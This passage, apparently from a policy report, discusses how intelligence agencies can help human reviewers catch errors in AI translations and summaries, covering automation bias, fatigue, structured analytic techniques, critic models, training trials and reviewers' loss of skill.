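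Money has a limited effect on how well people catch an AI's errors. In one experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. Half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. They did better overall, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy, and intelligence analysts seldom get such instant feedback. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on a test with a model that the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on the questions. Payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, while people without the AI scored 27%.

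If two reviewers work independently and each catches 70% of errors, only 9% get past both. But in Skitka and Mosier's *Automation Bias and Errors*, crews of two who watched the same aid together were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss what the aid failed to flag. An agency creates the same arrangement when a second linguist opens a file that shows the model's English translation and a colleague's approval. If she misses exactly what her colleague missed, the second review catches nothing new. A blind re-review would avoid this, though the agency should reserve it for outputs that could lead to serious action.

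The case for breaks and rotation rests on evidence that attention fades. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half-hour. European aviation rules have accordingly limited airport screeners to viewing X-ray images for about 20 minutes at a time.

Performance may decline less over time in skilled reading. In a British trial of nearly 1.2 million women, published in 2016, the second of two mammogram readers went through each batch in the opposite order, so that the two would tire on different women's scans. The cancer detection rate was 0.88%, against 0.87% when both readers used the same order, and the researchers found no sign that performance fell as a batch went on. A linguist replaying recordings works more like a mammogram reader than like someone watching a clock. She may still tire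 by her 160th item, since most mammogram batches were shorter than that. An agency could find out by comparing her unit's catch rate on planted errors before and after lunch. If the rate doesn't fall, the agency can spend its money on something other than preventing fatigue.

### The techniques that analysts already learn

Intelligence agencies had formal methods for challenging their own assumptions long before they had language models. The Senate committee found that in 2002 they mostly didn't use these methods on Iraq, because analysts were so sure it had weapons programmes. The CIA and other agencies have since taught the methods much more widely, under the name of structured analytic techniques.

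A key assumptions check is the simplest method. Analysts list everything that must be true for a conclusion to hold, then ask why they believe each item and what would change their minds. For the sentence about the rocket programme, the list would begin with "the parts are for rockets". Asking why they believe that leads them to the March report, then to the summary and, if they keep asking, to a cousin who has never seen the drawings.

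A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more original ideas when a member really disagreed than when a member played devil's advocate. This suggests that managers would do better to protect an analyst who already doubts the prevailing view than to assign the role to one who doesn't.

In analysis of competing hypotheses, a method devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA, the analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Suppose she is trying to work out whether a buyer wants parts for rockets or for irrigation pumps. A doubling of shipments fits both explanations, so it doesn't help her choose. A report that the buyer insists on a heat-resistant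 alloy useless in pumps would count heavily against the pump explanation.

The analysis of competing hypotheses seems sensible but has done poorly in experiments. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same intake who had not. On a problem with a calculable answer, the untrained analysts gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported that analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps, and found only mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers improved accuracy by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

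Defenders of the technique can fairly say that a tidy probability puzzle leaves out most of its purposes, such as thinking of explanations that nobody had considered and leaving a record that a colleague can criticise. Those purposes call for different tests, which an agency that has taught the technique for decades could have run.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of a key assumptions check on AI text. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. People who first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer of the flawed drafts than people who answered what-if questions, but they did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between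 participants and tasks, the assumptions group dropped from first to last for accuracy. These results are too inconsistent to support a training programme.

None of these techniques can recover a doubt that was left out of the table. If the analyst fills in her evidence from the model's summary, one row will say that a source with family access reports rocket parts, and even the most rigorous comparison will treat that as solid. She needs to fill in at least the decisive rows from the original reports. Letting a model complete the table has the same problem. It would save an hour, but she would be approving a larger and more impressive output than before.

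### A second model as critic

An agency could also have a second model check the first one's output for errors. The best evidence comes from a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of those cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average rating that three models from different families gave the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

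That is encouraging, but the test favoured the critics because the researchers inserted the errors, which the other three models were not particularly likely to share. Models may share more of the errors they make by themselves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one large set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models tend to drop the same sort of hedge from the same sort of report, a critic may not notice that a summary has left it out. The trial also combined the traffic light with the note on accuracy, so it can't show how much each contributed.

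A model used to critique a summary is more likely to help if it has the original reports and a narrow task. For example, if asked to list every expression of doubt that the summary left out, it might return "has never seen the drawings" with a link to the line in the source. The analyst can follow the link and see in seconds whether the model invented the quote, whereas she couldn't check a completeness score of 85% this way.

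An automated critic that flags errors can leave reviewers catching fewer of them if they stop checking the summaries it doesn't flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and reviewers working alone catch 35. A critic flags 30 of the 50, and the reviewers correct all of those. If they check the unflagged summaries as well as before, they will catch 14 of the other 20 errors, for a total of 44. If they stop checking them, the total is only 30. They must catch at least five of the 20 unflagged errors to match what they caught alone, and those errors may be harder to spot. An oversight body should therefore ask for the combined catch rate of reviewers and critic, and separately for the reviewers' catch rate on errors the critic missed.

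### Judging a course by what people do afterwards

Agencies have published very little about what they teach reviewers. Lakshmi Raman, speaking as the CIA's chief AI officer, called a trained workforce critical and human judgment of AI output "critically important", according to GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, but she did not say what the training contains. In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a responsible AI course for developers and users of its models. Nobody outside government knows whether the curriculum that the White House ordered in June 2026 includes practice at finding errors.

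An inspector would learn little about a course's effect from slides and attendance figures, and feedback forms might mislead her. Puppart and Aru's students felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely after reading the text they were given, but then did no better. In Clerc's classrooms, pupils' reports of their own understanding of AI did not reliably predict how they behaved with it. Knowing more may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

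She would learn more from a small trial. The agency could randomly choose half of its linguists to take the course now and have the rest take it in six months. In the meantime, it could give both groups the same planted errors. It should test them after a few weeks and again near the end of the six months, since Clerc's pupils were tested only two days after their lesson. The errors should include kinds that the course didn't cover, because Bahner's students learned only about the failure they had encountered.

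For the trial to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught, the agency would have to plant about 350 errors in each group's work. With 60 per group, the trial would be likely to detect only an improvement of about 24 percentage points or more. Planting one error a day in real work would take far too long, so the trial should be run as an announced exercise. Everyone will be more alert than usual, but the two groups can still be compared.

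Anyone evaluating a training course must also count the good translations that reviewers reject. Suppose a course raises a unit's catch rate from 50% to 70%, but also raises the share of good translations it rejects from 2% to 10%. If the unit handles 500 translations a day, of which 25 are wrong, it now catches five more errors and rejects 38 more good translations. If a linguist needs ten minutes to redo each of those 38, the agency spends more than six extra hours a day to catch the five errors. It may still decide that catching them is worth the time, but it should know how much time is involved.

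### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who check translations can lose skill over the years, even if they passed every test in their first, because checking does not give them the same practice as translating. An MIT study offers some evidence of such decline. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real. An AI assistant improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it, but by the fourth week they were 15.3% worse at judging new items without it. MIT News reports that roughly a quarter of them thought they were getting better.

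Professionals may lose skill too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in Polish clinics that had introduced AI for some patients. When doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so another change in the clinics, such as workload, may explain the drop. But if the AI was the cause, it affected experienced doctors within a few months.

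People can also pick up a model's faults. Vicente and Matute describe earlier work in which participants kept making an AI's systematic error after the AI was switched off. A linguist who reads two hundred translations a day in which the model has put "will" for "should" might eventually start making the same mistake.

As long as an agency relies on linguists to find a model's translation errors, it has to keep them able to translate unaided, even if the model translates better than they do. If it stops relying on them for this, their loss of skill no longer matters. Translating without the model one morning a fortnight would take about 5% of their time. The extra time needed would be less than that, because an inspector could use those translations as the blind second versions she needs anyway. Recruits have no existing skill to preserve, so they should probably spend their first months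 translating before they start reviewing.

Inspectors need practice as well. New Zealand's inspector-general has passed on the complaint that little training exists for overseeing AI, and general courses on how models work would fill only part of the gap. An inspector would learn more by taking the linguists' exercise, or an English version of it, and seeing which errors she missed. This would also make her better at writing errors to plant in such exercises.

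An inspector may soon need this experience for her own work. Britain's commissioner is looking for ways to use AI, and an obvious use is summarising interviews. A linguist might tell her, "I think I usually play the recording, but I couldn't swear to it for March." If the AI shortens this to "the linguist plays the recordings" and the inspector works from that summary, her report will record a check that the linguist never claimed to have made.
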